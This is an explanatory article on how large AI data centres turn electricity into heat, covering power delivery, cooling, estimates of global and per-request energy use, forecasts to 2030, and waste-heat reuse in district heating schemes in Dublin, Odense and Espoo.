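# The energy and heat of very large AI systems, and their use in overseeing AI

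## How AI data centres turn electricity into heat

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, full of computers that mainly train or run artificial intelligence models. People sometimes informally call such a site a "tensor farm", because its chips do arithmetic on tensors, which are large grids of numbers. Accelerators do most of this arithmetic. They are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large site holds tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators and draws between tens of megawatts and more than a gigawatt of electricity. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove as fast as the equipment produces it.

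It is hard to run very large AI systems without using a lot of electricity and releasing a lot of heat, and both are hard to hide. People who study how governments could oversee AI are therefore interested in both. Some propose monitoring AI development through its electricity use and heat. Others propose limiting the power supply to hold AI back. Critics of both ideas think it would be better to govern chips or the harmful effects of AI systems. Whether any of these approaches could work depends partly on ordinary engineering.

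### What the computers do

AI data centres do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine how it responds. The computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. Inference runs the finished model for users, for example to answer a question or write a program.

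Training and inference draw power in different patterns. A training run typically keeps thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how these sites behave as electrical loads. Meta's Llama 3 405B, for instance, trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. At their rated 700 watts each, the accelerators alone would draw about 11 megawatts. Because the chips work in step, they also pause together to exchange results or save their progress, and the site's power can then fall to 20–25% of its full level within seconds and recover just as fast. Power use for inference follows user demand, with daily and weekly peaks and irregular bursts in between.

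The power an AI chip draws varies widely with its workload. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power of H100 chips at a US national laboratory ten times a second. A chip drew an average of 696 watts at the peak of a stress test and 72.5 watts when idle. When they trained an image generator on 64 accelerators, the total power swung between roughly 12 and 48 kilowatts.

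The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, on the equivalent of some 100,000 H100s. That would take 58 days at full rated speed, but real runs are slower and take longer.

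Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. The conversion is rough because the result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin accelerator at 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about four H100s. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and faster, the chip is rated at 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and the H100 at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the same chip equals almost nine H100s.

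A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which a rule applies to a model or facility. For example, a law might require developers to report every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Estimating FLOP from electricity use requires several assumptions about the chips and how well the operator uses them.

### From the grid to the chip

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts, or joules per second. Energy is the total used over time. A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts for a year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. If it runs at half load, it uses 438 gigawatt-hours, but its grid connection and cooling plant must still be able to handle 100 megawatts. Power is therefore usually what limits construction, while electricity bills and national statistics are mostly based on energy.

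Electricity reaches the site at thousands of volts, 13.8 kilovolts in the typical layout that *EasyRider* (2026) describes, but the processor needs only 0.8 to 1.2 volts. Power equals voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. This reduces the heat lost in the wires, which rises with the square of the current. At 1 volt, delivering 5 kilowatts takes 5,000 amperes, so engineers make the last conversion as near to the chip as they can.

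On the way, the electricity passes through a transformer, which lowers the voltage, and through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load during an outage until backup generators start. Power distribution units then spread it among the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. A power supply in the rack turns alternating current into direct current, and regulators on the circuit board bring it down to the final voltage. Mughees and colleagues give typical losses for each stage:

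| Stage | Typical voltage after it | Energy lost in it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and distribution | 415–480 V, alternating | 2–3% |
| Uninterruptible power supply | 415–480 V, alternating | 2–4% |
| Rack power supply | about 48 V, direct | 4–6% |
| Regulators on the board | about 1 V, direct | 8–12% |

Multiplying these figures gives the chain an overall efficiency of between 77% and 85%. The largest single loss occurs in its last few centimetres.

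Losses also depend on how steady the load is. In *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026) estimated these losses from manufacturers' efficiency curves for the converters that step 240 volts down to 1 volt inside a rack. At a full load of 5 kilowatts, the converters deliver 90.4% of the power they take in. At 510 watts they deliver only 81.6%, because they consume some power themselves whatever the load. A load that switches between these two levels once a second, a crude imitation of training, gives an overall efficiency of 89.5%, while a constant load with the same average would give 91.0%. At a gigawatt site, that difference of 1.5 percentage points adds about 15 megawatts of heat.

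The layout is now changing. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a newer design in which a single converter turns the incoming supply, at 35 kilovolts for example, directly into 800 volts of direct current, which then runs into the rack. This removes a layer of distribution. NVIDIA, which promotes the design, says conventional systems are sometimes less than 90% efficient from end to end, and calculates that a wire of the same thickness carries 157% more power at 800 volts direct current than at 415 volts alternating current. The design reduces losses in the supply, but even if those losses fell to zero, the electricity would still become heat, in the chips instead of the converters.

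### Why nearly every joule leaves as heat

Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, whereas a factory that melts aluminium stores some of the energy in its product and an electric train uses some to climb hills. The computer's transistors charge and discharge tiny stores of electric charge billions of times a second, and each time the current meets resistance and warms the material. The electrical or light signals that carry the computer's results out of the building hold a negligible amount of energy. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses the working rule that one kilowatt of electricity in the computing equipment produces about one kilowatt of heat.

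The rest of the site also turns its electricity into heat. Electricity lost in power conversion is released as heat. Fans and pumps move air and water, and friction soon turns that motion into heat. The electricity that runs the cooling machines also becomes heat, which leaves the building with the heat they remove. Over any period longer than the heat takes to leave the building, the heat a site gives off therefore nearly equals the electricity it takes in, so an outsider who could measure one well would also know the other.

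### IT power and PUE

The meter at the site boundary records everything, including the cooling and the lights. IT power is the part that the computing equipment draws. The standard ratio between the two is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead, while a PUE of 1.5 means half a watt of overhead for every watt of IT power. The overhead's share of total power is 1 − 1/PUE, which is between 9% and 17% for a PUE between 1.1 and 1.2. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb that cooling usually makes up 60–80% of the overhead and electrical losses another 15–30%.

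PUE varies widely between sites. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.52. The average was 2.50 in 2007, fell quickly until about 2014, and has hardly moved in recent years because old sites stay in use. The large technology companies do much better. Google reports 1.09 across all its large data centres over twelve months, with individual sites between 1.04 and 1.15 (*Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*). The Uptime average counts each respondent's data centre once, whatever its size, so it is a poor guide to a new AI campus.

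From a boundary meter reading of 150 megawatts, an outsider would estimate about 138 megawatts of IT power using Google's average PUE, but only about 99 megawatts using the survey's.

PUE also doesn't count losses inside the computing equipment as overhead. The second meter measures the electricity entering that equipment, so losses in the rack power supplies and board regulators count as IT energy. Given the loss figures above, a site with an excellent PUE of 1.1 delivers only 75–80% of its electricity to the chips, and some of that goes to memory, networking and ordinary processors. Server fans count as IT energy too. If an operator replaces them with liquid cooling, total consumption can fall while PUE rises, because IT energy is the denominator and it has shrunk.

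### Why a dense rack needs liquid

Racks in most data centres produce a modest amount of heat. The most common range in the Uptime survey is still 4–5 kilowatts per rack. Respondents' typical racks average 7.8 kilowatts, or 11 including a small number of very dense new sites. About three-quarters of respondents have no rack that reaches 30 kilowatts.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, an AI rack, holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet just over two metres tall with a footprint of about half a square metre, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts. Its successor with Rubin chips draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Mughees and colleagues. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects it to rise a further fourfold by 2027. Designers accept this density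 because accelerators that share a task exchange data constantly, and short connections make the exchange faster.

How much coolant a rack needs follows from a simple heat balance:

Q = m × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat carried away per second, in watts; m is the mass of coolant flowing past per second, in kilograms; c is the coolant's specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree; and ΔT is its temperature rise between inlet and outlet. For water, c is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree.

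If a site gives off 100 megawatts and the water warms by 10 °C, then m = 100,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 2,390 kilograms a second. This is about 2.4 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. The water circulates in a loop, so the site does not consume this amount, but its pipes and pumps must be able to carry it. If the operator lets the water warm by 20 °C, the site needs only half the flow. Anyone who knows the flow and the two temperatures can use the same formula to calculate the heat.

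Water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms, because air weighs only about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and each kilogram absorbs a quarter as much heat as a kilogram of water. A common rule for air-cooled servers is 165 to 170 cubic feet of air a minute for each kilowatt, so a 10-kilowatt rack needs about 0.8 cubic metres a second, which ordinary fans can supply. A 120-kilowatt rack would need more than 9 cubic metres a second. To pass through a rack front of little more than one square metre, that air would have to flow through tightly packed electronics at about 7 metres a second. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so moving twelve times as much air with the same fans would in theory take about 1,700 times the power. Water that warms by 10 °C removes the same 120 kilowatts at a flow of less than 3 litres a second.

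A cold-water radiator in the rack's rear door is a partial solution. It can remove 30 to 40 kilowatts of heat, or somewhat over 50 with extra fans, but current AI racks produce much more.

### How the heat gets outdoors

In an air-cooled hall, fans in the servers blow hot air into the room, and larger units draw it over coils carrying cold water. With direct-to-chip liquid cooling, coolant flows through a metal plate on the chip. It then passes through a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the building's main water loop. Both kinds of site then need to remove the heat from the warmed water.

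If the water has to come back colder than the outdoor air allows, the operator needs a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, using a compressor to pump heat from the water to a hotter place. The chiller usually uses more electricity than anything else on the site except the computers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a large water-cooled chiller moves about seven units of heat for each unit of electricity. An air-cooled one they describe moves four when the outdoor air is 35 °C. Removing 100 megawatts of heat would therefore take about 14 megawatts of extra electricity with the water-cooled chiller or 25 with the air-cooled one, and all of that electricity also ends up as heat outdoors. Differences like these explain much of the spread in PUE and in the share of a data centre's electricity that goes to cooling. *Energy demand from AI*, by the IEA, gives that share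 as about 7% at efficient large sites and over 30% at inefficient company ones.

The last step is to release the heat into the outside air. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which cools the rest, much as sweat cools skin. It works best in dry air and uses a lot of water. A dry cooler blows air over closed coils and loses no water, but it cannot cool below the temperature of the air and takes up more room. A large tower unit handles 7 to 8 megawatts and the largest dry coolers about 2, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 13 to 15 tower units or 50 dry coolers, on or beside its buildings.

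The computers' power can change in a fraction of a second, but the water loops that cool them take much longer to respond. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) discusses this mismatch as a problem for controlling the cooling. The heat leaving a site therefore follows its electricity use with a delay, and mostly without the rapid swings that training causes.

The newest racks, which use Rubin chips, are cooled entirely by liquid and can take much warmer water, at 45 °C. That is hotter than the outdoor air in most places on most days. NVIDIA points out that dry coolers can then provide all the cooling without a chiller, and that the electricity saved can go to computing. The water leaves the racks even hotter, which makes it more useful for warming buildings, in some cases after heat pumps have raised its temperature further.

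## How much electricity the largest AI systems use

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was 17% more than the year before, while the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%. Data centres now use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, mostly for things other than AI, such as email, video streaming and online banking. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) splits the IEA's total into 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh for the rest.

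AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. They accounted for about three-quarters of the year's growth in data centres' electricity use, although they used only a third of the total. The IEA classifies a data centre as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators, so these figures only roughly separate AI from other computing.

### Capacity and consumption worldwide

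Capacity is the most power that a site's equipment can draw at once, and data centres rarely run at full load. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA report (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts the installed capacity of all data centres in 2025 at 114 GW, including cooling and other overhead. Running at full load, they would use about 1,000 TWh a year, but their actual use is 48% of that.

The IEA builds its totals from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It estimates how many are still running and gives each an average power:

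P = P<sub>idle</sub> + (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>idle</sub>) × u

Here P<sub>idle</sub> is the server's power when it does no useful work, P<sub>max</sub> is its highest power in operation, and u is its utilisation, the share of its computing capacity in use. The formula also works for a single chip. With the idle and peak power that Vercellino and colleagues measured for an H100, it gives an average of 384 watts at 50% utilisation. The IEA then adds storage and networking equipment and multiplies by a PUE that suits the type of data centre and the climate.

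Market research firms track shipments, but utilisation is much harder to observe, and the IEA takes its utilisation figures from US estimates. With 114 GW installed, changing the assumed average load by ten percentage points changes the estimated world total by about 100 TWh a year.

The Energy Institute, a professional body, publishes an S&P Global estimate of 788 TWh for data centres in 2025, over 60% more than the IEA's. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out and which probably uses 150–200 TWh. Our World in Data estimates that this could explain almost two-thirds of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in method, since S&P starts from the capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it operators use. The IEA's total is more useful here because mining has nothing to do with AI.

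The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, gives a capacity figure for AI alone, based on satellite images of 93 purpose-built AI data centres. They had a potential capacity of 17 GW in September 2026 and will have about 50 GW when complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The 17 GW is "potential" because operators fill a new data centre with servers gradually. The same centres had less than 2 GW two years earlier, and data centres of all types now have 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

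Epoch AI's own list held 96 AI sites in November 2026, with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI finds that such sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, compared with 48% for data centres in general. At 60–80% of capacity, the listed sites would use between 103 and 137 TWh a year.

Both lists leave out a lot of AI computing. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites and estimated that they made up 44% of the world's total. For all AI data centres, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. If capacity doubled from 15 to 30 GW during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW, and at 60–80% load the data centres would have used roughly 115–150 TWh. The IEA's consumption figure of 155 TWh is just above that range, so the two organisations more or less agree about how much electricity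 AI uses now, though they disagree much more about 2030.

The load is also very uneven geographically. Spencer and Singh attribute 224 of the 485 TWh to the United States, 117 to China and 72 to Europe. In Virginia, data centres use more than a quarter of the state's electricity.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Amazon built it for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The four largest sites are:

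| Site | Owner | IT power | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 has over a third more computing capacity than New Carlisle but 9% less power. Amazon installs its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, while SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mainly uses NVIDIA chips at Colossus 2.

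These are estimates, since operators seldom publish the numbers. Where Epoch AI knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise it infers the IT power from the cooling equipment visible from above, which is less reliable. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

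For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI normally assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak load, which brings the whole New Carlisle site to about 1,240 megawatts. At 60–80% of that capacity, the site would use 6.5 to 8.7 TWh a year. The world's data centres together used about 60 times as much in 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Over a year, power grows by a factor of 2.3 and computing capacity by a factor of 3.3. Computing per watt therefore rises by about 40% a year, which is also the rate at which Epoch AI finds that AI chips are becoming more efficient.

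The record for power at a single site may not keep doubling every ten months. Epoch AI expects the largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the doubling continued, the record would be above 3,500 megawatts by then.

A large developer also uses many sites at once. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives about 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity therefore roughly tripled each year.

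### One training run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. In mid-2026 it was still the largest publicly known training run. Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. This gave 246 million H100-hours, or hours of work by a single H100 chip.

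Dividing the energy by the chip-hours gives 1,260 watts per chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the rest went to other server parts, the network, cooling and losses in the power supply. If 100,000 chips did all the work, the run took a little over 100 days and drew 126 megawatts on average.

Grok 4's final training run used only 0.2% as much electricity as AI-focused data centres used in 2025. But the final run is a small part of developing a model, because companies also run many experiments and train models that they never release. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the final run took less than a quarter of the computing for research and development at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1.2 TWh.

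It is unclear how much of AI's electricity goes to developing models and how much to running them (inference). In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third. Spencer and Singh argued in April 2026 that the balance had already shifted decisively to inference. Our World in Data also thinks inference dominates, citing the small share of electricity used to train Grok 4, but that comparison counts only the final training run and leaves out experiments. Inference has probably grown faster since 2025 because of AI agents, so Epoch AI's estimate and Spencer and Singh's could both have been right when made.

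In the same 2025 study, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs drew over 100 megawatts and that their power draw was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, which would bring it to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. On that trend, a run at the end of 2026 that lasted as long as Grok 4's would use nearly 1 TWh.

### One request

A short text prompt uses very little electricity. Spencer and Singh collect three figures from 2025. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query, without explaining how he arrived at it. Microsoft researchers calculated a median of 0.34 watt-hours for models with more than 200 billion parameters. A 10-watt light bulb uses 0.34 watt-hours in about two minutes.

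Harder requests need far more. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. An agent plans a task and carries it out in several steps, calling the model each time and often using other software. The IEA report gives estimates for each, based mostly on tests of openly available models:

| Request | Electricity used by the accelerators |
|---|---|
| Text from a medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh |
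| Text from a large model | 0.31 Wh |
| Agent task without reasoning | 1.14 Wh |
| Text from a medium-sized model with reasoning | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh |

The medium-sized model is the same one throughout, so switching on its reasoning multiplied the energy used per answer by about 150. The agent in these estimates calls the model only four to six times. An agent that works on a program for hours may call it hundreds of times, so it could use far more than 50 watt-hours.

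Published energy figures for seemingly identical requests can differ by a factor of ten, partly because they include different things. The IEA's estimates cover only the accelerators. According to Epoch AI, these use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so the figure for the whole site would be about two and a half times as high. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

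Estimates of energy per request also depend on which requests are measured. A few very long requests can pull the average far above the median, which describes a typical short question. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 watt-hours for a prompt with 7,500 words of input and 40 watt-hours for one with 75,000. Each request also takes less energy in a real service than in a test, because the company processes many users' requests together on the same chips.

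Estimates also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used for its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the twelve months to May 2025, so two accurate estimates made a year apart could differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Why total use rises while each task needs less

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips explain only a little of this, because the leading chips do 30–40% more computing per watt each year, and at that rate a tenfold improvement would take seven to nine years. Most of the saving comes from software. Smaller models now match older, larger ones, and companies run them with less precise arithmetic, store results for reuse and keep their chips busier.

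The tenfold fall in energy use applies to a fixed task. Total consumption can still rise because people keep giving AI more and harder tasks. The IEA reports that the major providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. If each task took a tenth of the energy and total consumption still rose by half, AI systems did roughly 15 times as much work, or five times as much per user. This estimate ignores training and assumes that energy use fell at the same rate for all tasks.

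Agents account for a growing part of this work. Someone who chats with a model has to read each answer, which limits how many they ask for. Agents can keep working while their user does something else, and one user can run many of them.

Operators also have little reason to switch chips off when tasks need less computing. The chips cost far more than the electricity to run them, so operators want to keep them busy. If each request takes less computing, the company can cut its prices or offer a better model, and demand grows. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, where using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. AI's electricity use therefore depends mainly on how many chips companies install and how hard they run them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports, for example, that in the year to November 2026 the world's raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, while its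 capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 because the extra efficiency went into more work.

Ordinary chat can't account for much of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is about 2% of what these data centres used in 2025. A billion agent tasks a day at 50 watt-hours each would use 18 TWh a year. The future mix is hard to forecast because the companies that publish figures per prompt have not explained how they will divide their planned capacity between training, video, agents and other uses.

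### Forecasts for 2030

In the central scenario of its April 2026 report, the IEA forecast that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, including 465 TWh in AI-focused ones. It forecast 833 TWh if people adopt AI more slowly, and 1,008 TWh if they adopt it faster and suppliers overcome their shortages. With the same demand for AI as in the central scenario but greater efficiency, the forecast was 868 TWh, only 8% lower.

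The November *World Energy Outlook* raised the central forecast to about 1,000 TWh, close to the highest scenario from April. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the *Outlook*, puts that at an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030, more than Great Britain uses.

Epoch AI's projections are higher. Ostrovsky writes that US data centres for AI alone could reach 100 GW by 2030 if present trends continue. In the IEA's April forecast, 100 GW is the capacity of all US data centres, including those not used for AI. Data centres with 100 GW of capacity, running at 60–80% of it, would use 525–700 TWh a year, more than the April forecast for AI-focused data centres worldwide.

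Epoch AI's forecast extends the growth of recent years, during which the power of AI data centres has roughly doubled annually, while the IEA's starts from the number of servers it expects manufacturers to ship. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think the supply of high-speed memory, which every accelerator needs, will limit new AI servers to about 25 GW a year until 2027. The IEA also expects shortages of chip packaging and power equipment to slow construction. If suppliers expand faster than it assumes, its forecast will be too low. Our World in Data notes that some consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

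Forecasts that add up all announced projects are higher still and less reliable. Developers have asked to connect 230 GW of large loads, mostly data centres, to the Texas grid, whose record demand is 85 GW. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned power, so data centres will use about 25% of the planned power. That is probably somewhat too low, because sites that fall short of their plans will still use some electricity. The IEA's figure of 50 GW for the 93 AI sites is more reliable than these proposals because the sites are already under construction, but it also depends on developers finishing the later phases and filling the halls with chips.

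## How far the waste heat can be reused

A campus that draws a steady gigawatt gives off about 8.8 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of heat a year. The district heating network around Espoo, a city next to Helsinki, supplies 250,000 users with about 2 million MWh a year, according to Fortum (2026), the energy company that runs it. The campus gives off more than four times as much heat as the network supplies.

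Most data centres throw nearly all their heat away. Those in the EU reuse about 2% of their energy on average, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres*, a factsheet from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases. Most of the heat is only lukewarm, the data centres are often far from anyone who could use it, and few people want it in summer.

### Why the heat cannot become electricity again

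Operators are short of power, so the obvious use for the heat would be to turn it back into electricity. Thermodynamics limits the share of heat that any engine can convert:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T<sub>cold</sub> ÷ T<sub>hot</sub>

Here T<sub>hot</sub> is the temperature of the heat source and T<sub>cold</sub> that of the surroundings, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). For water at 45 °C and surroundings at 15 °C, the limit is 1 − 288/318, or about 9%. For steam at 600 °C in a power station, it is 67%.

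Water cools as it gives up its heat, so the 9% figure, which assumes a source that stays at 45 °C, is too high. An ideal engine that cooled the water to 15 °C would convert only about 5% of the heat into work. Real engines reach perhaps half of the ideal efficiency over such small temperature differences. A gigawatt campus might recover 25 to 45 megawatts, using machinery large enough to handle a gigawatt of heat. It could save more power than that by doing without chillers.

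### How a heat pump makes it useful

Water at 45 °C can heat a greenhouse or a well-insulated house directly, but many district heating networks send out water at 70 °C or more. A heat pump can supply heat at that higher temperature. It works like the chillers described earlier, except that the heat it gives off is put to use. A fluid with a low boiling point absorbs heat from the data centre's warm water and evaporates. An electric compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter, and the vapour condenses and passes its heat to the network's water. A valve then lowers the pressure, the fluid cools, and the cycle starts again.

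The coefficient of performance (COP) of a heat pump is the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses. The delivered heat includes the electricity, which also ends up as heat in the water. With a COP of 4, a quarter of the delivered heat comes from the electricity and three-quarters from the servers. To take up 10 megawatts of server heat, the heat pump needs 10 ÷ (4 − 1), or about 3.3 megawatts of electricity, and delivers about 13.3 megawatts of heat.

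The highest possible COP is T<sub>hot</sub> ÷ (T<sub>hot</sub> − T<sub>cold</sub>), where T<sub>hot</sub> is now the temperature of the delivered heat and T<sub>cold</sub> that of the source. A warmer source therefore saves electricity. Slides on Irish district heating from the Institute of Refrigeration put recovered heat at 25–35 °C from air-cooled data centres and 40–60 °C from those with direct liquid cooling. For a network that needs water at 75 °C, and heat pumps that reach half of the theoretical COP, the difference looks like this:

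| Heat source | Highest possible COP | Electricity needed to deliver 100 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Winter air at −5 °C | 4.4 | 46 MWh |
| Air-cooled data centre, 30 °C | 7.7 | 26 MWh |
| Liquid-cooled data centre, 50 °C | 13.9 | 14 MWh |

The table includes winter air because it is a free heat source available everywhere. A heating company that would otherwise burn gas can use a data centre's waste heat instead. For a company that would otherwise run heat pumps on outside air, the waste heat saves only part of the pumps' electricity, up to two-thirds in this example.

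The standard measure of reuse is the energy reuse factor (ERF):

ERF = energy reused outside the data centre ÷ total energy the data centre uses

The energy reuse factor (ERF) runs from 0 to 1, and its value depends on where the heat is metered. Suppose the 10 megawatts of servers are at a site with a PUE of 1.2, which draws 12 megawatts in total. If the operator delivers the 10 megawatts of heat as warm water to a heat pump outside the site, the ERF is 10/12, or 0.83. Measuring the 13.3 megawatts after the heat pump, but leaving the pump's electricity out of the total, would give 1.11, which is impossible.

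### Schemes in Ireland, Denmark and Finland

Ireland's first large district heating network opened in 2023 in Tallaght, a suburb of Dublin. It warms council offices, a library and a university campus with heat from an Amazon data centre, and its builders planned to add 133 apartments, according to The Irish Times' *Excess heat from Dublin data centre to warm local buildings* (2023). DatacenterDynamics' *AWS Dublin data center contribute new district heating scheme* reports that Amazon provides the heat free and that the network's own heat pumps raise its temperature.

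Codema's *Tallaght District Heating Scheme*, a project page from Dublin's energy agency, reports that the network distributed 3,770 MWh of heat in its first year, an average of 430 kilowatts. A gigawatt campus gives off 3,770 MWh of heat in less than four hours. The network should grow, since SEAI's *Tallaght District Heating*, from Ireland's sustainable energy authority, estimates 270,000 MWh over 30 years, an average of 9,000 MWh a year.

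Meta's data centre in Odense, Denmark, supplies a much larger scheme. In 2017 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pass its heat to the local heating company, Fjernvarme Fyn. The first phase had nine heat pumps with a combined output of 24 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 households, according to the Copenhagen Centre on Energy Efficiency's *Fjernvarme Fyn utilization of surplus heat from data centers*. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Waste heat recovery from data centres* says Meta designed the site to donate up to 100,000 MWh a year. After an expansion, the heat pump plant should recover 215,000 MWh a year and heat more than 12,000 homes, according to *Largest Danish heat pump installation utilizing surplus heat from data center* by Ramboll, an engineering firm that helped design the plant. Both annual totals are design figures, whereas the Tallaght figure is heat that customers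 received.

The original Odense figure is 1.1% of the heat from a gigawatt campus, and the expanded figure is 2.5%. At Odense's rate of about 18 MWh per home, a gigawatt campus could heat nearly half a million homes, but the largest such campus in operation, Amazon's, is beside New Carlisle, Indiana, a town of about 2,000 people.

Fortum and Microsoft are building what Fortum calls the world's largest scheme of this kind, at two sites in Espoo and neighbouring Kirkkonummi. Fortum started its heat pump plants there in May 2026, but so far they take heat from outside air and use electric boilers. Heat from the data centres will arrive in stages from 2027, as Microsoft completes them. Fortum expects this heat eventually to cover about 40% of the network's demand, or some 800,000 MWh a year.

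Microsoft chose the locations with heat in mind, according to Fortum's *Data centres Helsinki region*, which lists a nearby heating network, a large plot, a secure supply of low-carbon electricity and good data connections as requirements for such a site. About 75% of the data centres' waste heat should end up in the network over a year. If Fortum's heat pumps have a COP of 4, the servers will contribute 600,000 of the 800,000 MWh that the pumps deliver. At a 75% recovery rate, the two data centres would then give off about 800,000 MWh of heat a year, which corresponds to an average draw of roughly 90 megawatts, less than a tenth of what a gigawatt campus draws.

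### What supporters expect from reuse

Supporters of reuse have a good case on temperature. The newest AI racks take in water at 45 °C and return it hotter, and some modern low-temperature heat networks could use that water with little or no help from a heat pump. The Copenhagen Centre on Energy Efficiency calls data centre heat in general "low quality" because it rarely exceeds 50 °C. AI data centres are therefore better heat sources, per megawatt, than the air-cooled sites that supply most existing schemes.

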